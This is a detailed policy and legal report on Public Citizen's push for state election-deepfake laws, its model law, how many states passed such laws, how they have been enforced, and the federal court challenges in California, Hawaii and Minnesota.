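# Public Citizen's campaign for state election-deepfake laws and what it learned after 2024

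## What did Public Citizen ask the states to do?

Public Citizen is a nonprofit consumer-advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C., founded in 1971, with about 500,000 members and supporters. Since 2023 it has campaigned for laws on election deepfakes. These are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that show a candidate saying or doing something that did not happen. The group drafted a model law for state legislators to copy or adapt, sent staff to testify for similar bills, and keeps a public table of state deepfake bills (the tracker).

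Public Citizen's concern is largely about timing. In May 2023 it described an "October surprise", a fake video that spreads just before Election Day, when the candidate has no time to deny it and no convincing way to prove it false. Public Citizen (2024) later gave Oregon legislators a real example, a fake recording of a Slovak party leader apparently discussing how to rig the vote, which circulated two days before Slovakia's election. It said people believed the clip had influenced the result, but gave no evidence for this. In the same testimony, Public Citizen also warned that once fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

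### From the federal commission to the states

Public Citizen first took its request to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A federal statute already bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking or acting for a rival in a way that damages the rival. In May 2023 Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against 'Fraudulent Misrepresentation' Applies* asked the commission to confirm that the statute covers deliberately deceptive AI ads. On 22 June the commissioners split 3–3 on whether even to seek public comment on the petition, so it failed. Some commissioners doubted that the agency had the authority and objected that the petition did not name the regulation it sought to change.

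Public Citizen tried again on 13 July with a second *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), which named the regulation and set out the legal theory that someone who attributes false words to a candidate is in effect speaking "for" that candidate and hiding who the true speaker is. The ban would not cover parody, because it deceives nobody, or a fake with a sufficiently prominent label.

The Republican National Committee disagreed, arguing that the statute bars impersonation, not deception in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. It cited fake images of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted without ever claiming to act for Trump. The objection is serious because the statute's wording concerns who is speaking, not whether the content is true. Even supporters of a rule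 conceded that the statute covers only candidates and their agents, not political action committees or anyone else.

After receiving more than 2,000 comments, the FEC voted on 19 September 2024 not to start a rulemaking. In its closing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), it promised to apply the statute case by case. In place of a new regulation, it issued an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024). Under this rule the statute is "technology neutral", so it covers fraud committed with AI as well as fraud committed with a forged signature. By its own terms, the rule binds neither the commission nor the public. It also leaves open whether a deepfake of an opponent is fraudulent misrepresentation, which is the question Public Citizen had most wanted settled.

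In their *Statement* on the interpretive rule, two FEC commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called it an important and bipartisan step. The chairman, Sean Cooksey, argued that regulating AI in campaign messages would exceed the FEC's authority and risk trampling on free speech. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said the FEC had "punted".

The tied vote of June 2023 explains the state campaign better than the September 2024 decision, which came about ten months after the campaign began, too late to have caused it. Straight after the tied vote, Common Dreams' *FEC Rejects Public Citizen Petition to Regulate Political Deepfakes* carried a call for "Congress and states" to act immediately. On 20 November 2023 Public Citizen (2023) launched the tracker, which gives each bill's state, number and status. Five states had laws at that point (California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas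 and Washington), and Public Citizen listed bills in four more. A state law could also reach anyone who spreads a fake, which the FEC could not do.

Public Citizen also turned to state election officials. On 22 January 2024 Public Citizen (2024) announced petitions in Alabama, Louisiana and Wisconsin, filed jointly with Common Cause, another advocacy group. As in its federal strategy, the group asked agencies to read existing law as covering deepfakes. Holman's *Alabama Petition for Rulemaking on Deepfakes* and Public Citizen and Common Cause's Louisiana *Petition for Rulemaking* (2024) relied on state laws against posing as a candidate's spokesman, which resemble the federal law but apply to any person. Holman's *Wisconsin Petition for Rulemaking on Deepfakes* had a stronger legal basis. Wisconsin forbids anyone to knowingly publish a false representation about a candidate that is meant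 to affect voting, and a deepfake fits that description no matter who appears to be speaking.

In all three petitions, Public Citizen argued against waiting for the legislature because it was unlikely to act in time for the 2024 election. That prediction was too pessimistic. According to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, Wisconsin enacted a law in March 2024 and Alabama in May, while Louisiana's legislature passed two bills that the governor vetoed.

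### The model law, clause by clause

Each petition had the model law attached. It is a disclosure law, which allows an election deepfake if it is labeled as made or altered by AI. A prohibition law forbids certain election deepfakes even if they are labeled. *Deepfakes in Elections* (Underhill and Kuckuk, 2025), an April presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures, put Minnesota and Texas in the prohibition group and nearly all the other states with laws in the disclosure group.

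Public Citizen bases its case for disclosure on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In testimony to Maine legislators, it called labelling a transparency measure, not a restriction on content. It argues that courts strongly protect political speech but not fraud, and that a voter who knows a clip is fake has not been defrauded. Under this approach, a malicious fake stays legal as long as it is labelled. The approach also assumes that voters notice labels and discount what they hear, but Underhill and Kuckuk reported that research had not clearly shown that labels work.

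Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* starts from "synthetic media": an image, audio recording or video of a person that someone has created or intentionally manipulated, with digital technology, to be realistic but false. Synthetic media becomes a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" if it depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure" their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, and if it also meets one of two tests:

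- a reasonable person would take it to show a real individual saying or doing something that never occurred; or
- it would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding from the one that the unaltered original would give.

The first test suits a wholly invented scene, and the second suits an edit, such as a real interview with the word "not" cut out. Neither covers a fake of an election official announcing the wrong polling day, because the definition applies only to candidates and parties.

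The central rule bars any "person, corporation, committee, or other entity" from distributing such a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the distributor "knows or should have known" that it is one. "Should have known" covers carelessness, so a distributor who did not know is still liable if a sensible person would expect them to have known.

The ban does not apply to a deepfake labeled "This audio has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", with "image" or "video" in place of "audio" as needed. On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in a size that the average viewer can easily read. In an audio clip, a voice must read it clearly at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in clips longer than two minutes. The January 2024 version also required the written label to be at least as large as any other text on screen, but the current version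 does not.

The depicted candidate may ask a court for an injunction ordering publication to stop. The state's election agency may also impose a fine of up to $1,000, rising to $5,000 if the violator intended to cause violence or bodily harm and to $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years. The $10,000 provision is loosely drafted because it depends on "prior convictions under this section", yet the section creates only civil penalties and no crime.

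The exemptions protect four groups:

- broadcasters that show a deepfake in genuine news coverage and acknowledge doubts about its authenticity;
- broadcasters that take payment to air a deepfake after a good-faith effort to check it, or that federal law obliges to carry a candidate's advertisement;
- news websites and periodicals that clearly state that the material does not accurately represent the candidate;
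- makers and distributors of satire or parody.

Much of this wording matches a California statute, the California Legislature's *Elections* (2019), sometimes word for word. The differences matter more than the resemblance.

| | California Legislature | Public Citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Period before the election | 60 days | 90 days |
| Definition | Must look authentic and also give a fundamentally different impression from the original | Either of two tests is enough |
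| Distributor's state of mind | "Actual malice", plus intent to injure the candidate or deceive voters | "Knows or should have known" |
| Candidate's remedies | Injunction, with priority in the court's calendar; damages | Injunction |
| Agency fines | None | Up to $1,000, $5,000 or $10,000 |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Not stated |
| Online services | Keeps their federal immunity | Not mentioned |

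"Actual malice" is a term from libel law for knowing that something is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Public Citizen's standard is much easier to meet. The California law it borrowed from defined the phrase "materially deceptive audio or visual media" and used it throughout. Public Citizen replaced the definition but left the phrase, now undefined, in several exemptions, including the one for satire.

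Public Citizen has told the US Senate that its model legislation helped several state legislatures. *An Act to Prohibit Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* (Collins, 2024), an Arkansas bill, follows the model almost clause by clause, including its puzzling reference to convictions, but fixes the exemptions by using the defined term in them. The bill failed in May 2025.

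### One clip, four ways

Suppose Dana Reyes is running for state senate. Ten days before the vote, Tom, who supports her opponent, uses a voice-cloning tool to make a 40-second recording in which Reyes seems to promise donors that she will close the county hospital. He posts it online without a label.

Tom has broken the model law. The clip is realistic but false, and he made it to damage Reyes. It meets the first test because a reasonable listener would think she had said it, and that is enough, so it doesn't matter that there is no original to compare it with for the second test. The vote is less than 90 days away, and Tom knows the clip is fake because he made it. Reyes can seek an injunction, and the election agency can fine him up to $1,000 for a first violation.

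The fine would do little for her before polling day, but an injunction might help if a judge heard the case at once. California told its courts to give these cases priority. Public Citizen's draft surprisingly leaves out this instruction, although the group started its campaign because there is so little time to act before a vote.

If Tom adds the prescribed sentence, spoken clearly at the start and the end, the clip becomes lawful, even though the words are still false and he still means to harm her. In a state with a prohibition law like Minnesota's, the label would not make the clip lawful. The prescribed sentence is also weaker than the disclosure Public Citizen had proposed to the FEC, which would have told the audience that the content "does not represent real events". A listener who hears only that AI "manipulated or generated" the audio could think it was a real recording that someone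 had cleaned up.

In a third version, Tom runs a comedy account and posts a clip in which a fake Reyes vows to replace the hospital with a trampoline park. He needs no label because the satire exemption covers him, and a reasonable person would probably not believe the clip anyway. A deadpan parody that fools some viewers would be harder to judge because the draft does not define satire or parody. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, raised this problem with the FEC and argued that it could discourage lawful speech.

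Finally, suppose a stranger hears Tom's original, unlabelled clip, believes it and reposts it. She is safe if nothing about the clip would have made a sensible person suspicious. But if Reyes has already denounced it on the local news, or the replies beneath it are full of warnings, the election agency could argue that she should have known it was fake. Her own good intentions may not help, because the draft puts the intent requirement in the definition of the deepfake and not in the rule against distributing it. Under a literal reading, Tom's intent is enough, whereas California required the distributor to have the intent.

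The model law protects people who unknowingly repost a deepfake only if their ignorance was reasonable. Public Citizen's own summaries describe a more lenient rule. Ilana Beller, who runs its state work on the issue, gave Alaska legislators a set of slides early in 2025. The slides, *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots* (2025), list among the key elements of such legislation that it "only covers people who knowingly circulate a deepfake", and add that people who repost one unknowingly are not liable. Beller's *In Support of S. 23* (2025), for Vermont legislators, repeats both points. She was describing such laws in general in Alaska and a particular bill in Vermont, and individual bills may well contain these protections.

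The slides and the model law differ more on platforms. Beller's Alaska slides list protection for platforms that make a "reasonable effort" to prevent deepfakes; the Vermont slides use the phrase "good faith effort". The model law gives a defence of that kind only to broadcasters. Its exemption for websites covers only those that routinely carry news and commentary, and only when they clearly state that the clip is inaccurate. A social network that left Tom's clip online after a complaint from Reyes would have to argue that it did not "distribute" the clip, or rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. To provide the protections on Beller's slides, a legislator would have to add a clause for platforms and delete the words "or should have known".

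## How many states passed such laws, and have they been enforced?

By November 2026, 33 states had passed a law on election deepfakes, and 31 still had one. Reporters covering the 2024 and 2026 campaigns found complaints, lawyers' letters and an open state investigation, but reported no penalties under any of these laws.

### Counting the states

According to Public Citizen's *Twenty States Enact Laws to Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2024), the number of states with election-deepfake laws rose from five in November 2023 to more than 15 in May 2024, when Alabama, Arizona and Colorado enacted theirs, and reached 20 with Delaware's that October. Montana became the 25th in May 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. A year later, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* named Maryland as the 30th. By July 2026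 the group counted 31, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*.

A count from Public Citizen's tracker on 9 November 2026 differs slightly from these announcements. The tracker lists at least one enacted bill in 33 states, but a court has struck down Hawaii's law and Massachusetts's has expired, which leaves 31.

| | Public Citizen's figure | States that had ever enacted a law | States that still had one |
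|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| May 2025 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| May 2026 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 33 | 31 |

Seven states passed their first law between Public Citizen's announcements of 25 and 30 states (Nevada, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Maine, Tennessee, Vermont and Maryland), although the total rose by only five. Public Citizen seems to have switched from counting every state that had passed a law to counting only those that still had one. The total of 25 appears to include Massachusetts, whose law had lapsed three months before that announcement, while the total of 30 leaves out both Massachusetts and Hawaii.

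Massachusetts hardly belonged in the total. The state enacted its law on 20 November 2024, two weeks after the election, and set it to expire on 1 February 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

The tracker is also more reliable on which laws legislatures passed than on what happened to them afterwards. It marks Hawaii's law as struck down but doesn't note that a federal judge ruled against two 2024 California laws in August 2025. California still counts as a state with such laws because it has others, the newest from September 2026.

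### Why other totals differ

Ballotpedia counted 21 states with such laws in January 2025 and 28 in both July 2025 and January 2026. Those numbers match the tracker if every state that ever passed a law is included. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin 2025) compared the laws of only 18 states in January 2025, omitting Florida, Massachusetts and Mississippi, which the tracker includes.

The figure of 16 in *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) is harder to explain because the article does not list the states. It may be the number of states that passed their first law during 2024, since the tracker shows 16 of those, or it may come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), whose October 2024 page is among the article's sources.

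Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that by October 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures listed about 31 states with election-deepfake laws, at least 28 of which required disclosure. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*, published during the same campaign, put the total at 29 but did not name every state, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

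Each of these totals counts every law equally, though the laws differ widely in what they cover and how they punish violations. Larkin found that the Texas law covers only video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice on the telephone. The Idaho and Wisconsin laws cover audio and video but not still images. Minnesota can imprison a repeat offender for up to five years, while Utah's courts can impose a civil penalty of no more than $1,000 per violation.

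### Which laws were in force on election day 2024?

Twenty states had enacted election-deepfake laws by 5 November 2024, but some of those laws may not have been in force by then. The tracker and Public Citizen's announcements give no start dates, and a law may take effect months after a governor signs it.

California's governor signed three deepfake laws in September 2024, but only one took effect immediately, and the other two were due to start in 2025 (Nguyễn, 2024, *2 of California’s 3 new deepfake laws are being challenged in court*). On 2 October a federal judge blocked the one in effect, except for a provision on audio. The new laws, described in September as some of the country's toughest, therefore gave voters very little protection in November. The judge's order did not cover the state's 2019 statute, on which Public Citizen had based much of its model law.

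Two months after the election, Larkin mentioned a lawsuit against Minnesota's law but no other court order blocking a state's law. Most of the remaining 19 states therefore probably had a law in force on election day, though the exact number depends on the start date in each statute.

### No prosecutions in 2024

In September 2024, Public Citizen's Ilana Beller told Nguyễn that none of the laws had been tested in court and that their effect was unclear. She said a court might need several days to order someone to take a deepfake down, and the damage could be done by then. She thought the laws might still deter people.

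The delay she described affects most of the laws. Larkin found that 14 of the 18 states allowed injunctions, the most common remedy. In New Hampshire, only the candidate or election official shown in the deepfake could seek one, while Hawaii also allowed its attorney general, its campaign spending commission and groups representing voters to do so. Allowing more parties to seek an injunction makes it more likely that someone will, but it does not speed up the judge's decision.

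Larkin found "no apparent prosecutions" after the election and called the laws "largely symbolic". The laws may have deterred people, as Beller hoped, or there may have been little to prosecute.

Tuquero's reporting mostly supports the second explanation. The expected wave of AI misinformation never arrived, and much of the misleading video that went viral was real footage edited without AI. Purdue University researchers who built a database of political deepfakes found that most were satire. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

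One of the Purdue researchers, Daniel Schiff, did give state laws some of the credit, along with public-awareness efforts and the technology companies' precautions, which applied in every state. Comparing states with and without such laws might have separated these causes, but Tuquero's article cites no such comparison. Alex Kolodin, who sponsored one Arizona law, told the Arizona Capitol Times that nobody had needed to enforce it in 2024.

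### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known deepfake of the 2024 campaign led to criminal charges, but not under a deepfake law. In January 2024, Democratic voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a magician to make the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1.

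State prosecutors charged the consultant with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Thirteen of the charges were felonies. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for breaking its rules on caller ID and call spoofing, the practice of disguising where a call comes from. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

New Hampshire had no election-deepfake law when the calls went out. It enacted two in July and August 2024, and Larkin describes the robocall as a catalyst for them. The case is therefore good evidence that such deepfakes happen, but not of how well the new laws work. The penalties in Public Citizen's model law are modest. A first violation would have cost the consultant at most $1,000, unless he had meant to cause violence.

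### Complaints in 2026

Candidates began invoking the laws more often in the 2026 midterms. The most prominent case was in Texas, where the Republican lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, posted two ads with AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin. One showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint with the Travis County sheriff on 19 September (Leggio 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*), and Patrick's campaign took the ads down the next day.

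Texas forbids deepfake videos within 30 days of an election, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. Counted back from election day, 3 November, the period began on 4 October, two weeks after the ads had gone. Goodwin argued that it should be counted from the start of early voting on 19 October, which would put its beginning on 19 September, the day she complained. The phrase "within 30 days of an election" favours Patrick because it does not mention early voting. But Goodwin had a practical point, since a deepfake can mislead an early voter as easily as someone who votes on the last day. Public Citizen's 90-day window would have avoided the argument, as the ads were online 45 days before the election.

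Patrick's spokesman also called the ads "an obvious parody". In Texas that defence depends on the maker's intent, because the statute defines a deepfake as a video created to deceive and does not require that a reasonable viewer would believe it. Walker wrote about the dispute again on 2 October and reported no charge.

Oregon's disclosure law also had its first test in 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary, had run AI-made ads against the sitting Democrat, Janelle Bynum. One showed her and the state's governor with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. After a complaint, the Secretary of State's office opened an investigation in July, which was still under way when Axios asked about it. Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000. He told officials that the ads were too outlandish for anyone to mistake for reality. His defense may succeed, because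 13 of the 18 laws Larkin compared, apparently including Oregon's, cover only material that a reasonable person would believe.

The result in Oregon will come too late to affect the primary. An investigation after the vote can punish a candidate and perhaps discourage the next one, but it cannot stop a deepfake before people vote, which is what Public Citizen most wanted.

Arizona's two laws are so limited that a realistic fake can break neither. In October 2025 someone posted a six-second video in which Governor Katie Hobbs appeared to promise that voters would not recognise their state by the end of her next term. It drew more than 10,000 views after a Republican state senator shared it. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that the video broke neither law. One requires a label, but only within 90 days of an election, and the video appeared more than a year before the vote. The other, Kolodin's,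 allows a judge to declare a video fake but not to order its removal or punish whoever made it. Walker pointed to a dispute in the suburbs east of Phoenix in September 2026 as another possible test.

Elsewhere, candidates relied on lawyers' letters. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic congressional candidate Rebecca Cooke wrote to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, about a video in which an AI-generated Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Van Orden answered with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". A Democratic candidate in North Carolina sent a similar letter, although her state has no law on AI in campaign ads.

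The threat of legal action may have worked in Texas, where the ads disappeared within a day, but it failed in Wisconsin. Two cases are too few to show why the outcomes differed, though a criminal complaint to a sheriff is more serious than a letter.

### More AI ads, and few labels

These disputes involve a very small share of the AI-made advertising in 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) found at least $19.7 million of spending on such ads by late May. The figure had reached almost $80 million, on at least 164 ads, by early September, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). In mid-October, the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) raised it to $137 million. Greenwood reports that this count covered 220 ads in 34 states, 81 percent of them from Republican advertisers and 12 percent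 from Democrats. After the election, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting the journalism institute Poynter.

All of these figures are probably too low. Wesleyan's researchers look for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports and flag suspicious images themselves, so they miss any ad in which the use of AI is well hidden. Better detection and more news coverage could explain some of the rise since 2024, but they could hardly explain all of an increase of more than 3,000-fold.

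Spending on AI ads rose sharply between the two elections even though the number of states with a law grew from 20 to 31, which casts some doubt on the idea that the laws deter people. But the laws were meant only to make campaigns label certain uses of AI, so the share of ads with labels is a fairer measure. In September, 69 percent of the ads on Wesleyan's list had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. By October, the share without one was 73 percent.

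The 73 percent figure doesn't measure how many ads were illegal, because Wesleyan counts any ad that AI generated or enhanced, even one that merely uses an invented background, while most state laws cover only false depictions of people. Many of those laws also apply only close to an election. Greenwood said that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, and no federal law requires one. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz, two political scientists who help direct the Wesleyan project, attribute the missing disclaimers to this patchwork of state laws.

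Under a disclosure law, a deepfake can run until election day if it is labelled, even though its content is still false. This is true even in New Hampshire, where the label is unusually frank and must say that the clip "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". In Wisconsin, the video of Cooke would comply with the deepfake law if it carried the right label, even if the words she appears to say stayed the same. Cooke might still have a claim under the state's older ban on false statements about candidates, on which Public Citizen based its petition there.

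A label disclosing that the Biden robocall was fake would have ruined it, because it depended on listeners believing it. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that deepfake attack ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake.

An advertiser who wants to leave off the label may be able to afford the penalty. Arizona's fine is $10 a day and starts only after a politician asks a court to intervene, so an unlabelled deepfake that stayed up for the whole 90 days would cost its maker at most $900. Average spending on the AI ads on Wesleyan's October list was about $620,000 per ad. Colorado's penalty is, in some circumstances, at least a tenth of what the advertiser spent on promotion, which would be about $62,000 for an average ad on the list.

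## How have the laws fared in court?

Federal judges have ruled against election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, mainly because the laws restricted more political speech than the states could justify. Minnesota's law remains in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. None of the three states adopted Public Citizen's model law as written, although the group supported the main California law.

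### The two California laws

The California case began with a mock campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published on 26 July 2024. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the ad a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued the same day.

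AB 2839 banned anyone from knowingly distributing, "with malice", realistic fake content that showed a candidate saying or doing something they hadn't, if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in the result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasted until 60 days after it. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages.

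Unlike Public Citizen's model law, AB 2839 prohibited ordinary deepfakes even if they were labeled. Apart from some exemptions for the media, a label made a deepfake lawful only if the deepfake was satire or parody, or if candidates were depicting themselves. The label had to be at least as large as any other text on screen.

AB 2655 required large online platforms to block some deceptive election content, label other fakes, and give Californians a way to report what the platforms had missed.

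### Why AB 2839 failed

On 2 October 2024 John Mendez, a judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, gave Kohls a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) applied strict scrutiny, the test US courts use for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, restricting no more speech than its purpose requires. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but found the law far too broad.

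California compared AB 2839 to defamation law, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, not actual harm, and that almost anything might affect a candidate's "electoral prospects". He suggested that even AI-generated estimates of voter turnout could count as content that undermines confidence in an election. He also thought the state had less restrictive options, since candidates could answer a fake with their own speech and could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

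The satire label was a separate problem because text of the required size would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. But Mendez wrote that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". He considered it reasonable to require spoken labels in audio recordings, at the same intervals as in the model law, and left that requirement in force.

Mendez gave his final ruling on 29 August 2025, after the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined the case. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected the whole law and added several objections. He found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also let "almost anyone" act as a "censorship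 czar", because any recipient could sue. He found the law too vague as well, because nobody could know in advance whether a fake would do harm. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please some voters and repel others. The state's own lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody broke the law.

This time Mendez also rejected the audio rule, because AB 2839 applied it only to candidates depicting themselves and he saw no reason to single them out. He did not reject it as a burden on speakers.

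The permanent injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. On paper, California could still enforce AB 2839 against anyone else.

### The platform law and the appeal

AB 2655, by contrast, failed because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated 20 August, Mendez held that Section 230 preempted, or overrode, the state law, and he did not rule on the free-speech claims. His injunction covers only X Corp. and the video platform Rumble, but his reasoning applies to any online service that Section 230 shields.

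The law was due to start in January 2025. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* records that Mendez suspended enforcement on 3 January, with the agreement of all parties, and later extended the suspension.

California did not appeal the 2024 injunction, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The state filed an appeal on 19 September 2025, but the arguments the lawyers describe concern only AB 2655. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X Corp., also describes the appeal as about AB 2655. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and there is no report of a decision since.

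### California's second attempt

The legislature rewrote AB 2839 instead. Newsom signed the new version, AB 502, on 19 September 2026, and it took effect immediately to cover the November election. The changes, as shown in GovBuddy's *AB 502*, closely follow Mendez's criticisms. Ordinary recipients can no longer sue. Satire needs no label if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire. When a video does need a label, the letters can be as small as 4 percent of the video's height or width, whichever is less. The ban on candidate deepfakes now starts 30 days before an election.

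AB 502 also replaces the test of whether a fake is likely to harm a candidate with a test of whether the content would matter to how people vote or to their trust in the election. A flattering fake can meet the new test as easily as a damaging one, which should help with the objection about viewpoint. The test may still be too vague, because a judge must guess what would matter to voters.

AB 502 remains a prohibition law for ordinary deepfakes of an opponent. Official summaries published by CalMatters show that an earlier draft would have exempted any fake with a label disclosing the use of AI, but the final text omits that exemption. The final text may contain a larger gap, because it exempts deceptive content labelled as "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" without requiring that the content actually be satire. Read literally, this would let someone legally distribute a malicious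 fake by labelling it as satire.

### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 (SB 2687) was closer to Public Citizen's model because it allowed any deepfake with the right label. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for that year's elections.

Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election material in disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. The restrictions ran from February of each election year until the general election. The label had to be at least as large as any other text, and anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original. The law had no exemption for satire.

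The Babylon Bee sued together with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI-generated image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". To have standing to sue, they had to show a real injury or a credible threat of one. The state argued that they lacked standing because no reasonable viewer would believe satire. Park disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news and that the state had never promised not to prosecute.

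Park also applied strict scrutiny. The option of adding a label did not exempt the law, because a label compels people to say something they would otherwise leave out. She agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but held that it had not shown why less restrictive measures, such as rebutting false claims itself or teaching voters to recognise deepfakes, would fail. The state's expert agreed that teaching voters would help and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. Park did not accept that as a reason to restrict speech. Hawaii already banned false information about when and where to vote, and the state conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would also be defamation.

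### Minnesota

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. The law covers only people who know or reasonably should know that the deepfake is fake and who intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. Amendments in 2024 extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting. They also require state and local candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

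Kohls challenged the law in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The district court refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes the appeal ruling at length. The judges held that Kohls lacked standing. The statute covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and his videos fall outside it because he labels them as parody. He also argued that the law would deter others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence that it had, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

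Franson did have standing, because her post carried no label, but she had waited too long to seek a preliminary injunction, which is an emergency measure. She asked for one after 16 months, although she had known about the law from the start and had voted for it. The judges declined to give "guidance" on whether the law violates the First Amendment. They left that question, and Franson's request for a permanent injunction, to the district court.

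California had told Mendez that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and he found that AB 2839 covered it. In Minnesota, the same video fell outside the law because it was labeled a parody. If other judges follow the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, Minnesota's ban may be narrower than its wording suggests, since a prominent statement that a clip is fake could also exempt it.

X Corp. brought its own suit against the Minnesota law in 2025. Judge Laura Provinzino put its constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let X argue that Section 230 preempted the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in December 2025 she found X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim, because it had not shown that it ever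 distributes deepfakes with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. She did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the law.

The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the Kohls case. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated), the case is on hold for possible coordination with X's suit. The free-speech claims in both cases remain undecided.

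### Can a candidate answer a deepfake?

Public Citizen's *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes* is Robert Weissman's reply to Mendez's first ruling. He argued that a candidate cannot simply answer a deepfake with more speech, because that means asking voters to disbelieve their own eyes and ears, and that a label was therefore the least restrictive remedy that would work. He also thought that the satire label and the font-size rule had influenced the decision, and that other states should not use it as an excuse for inaction.

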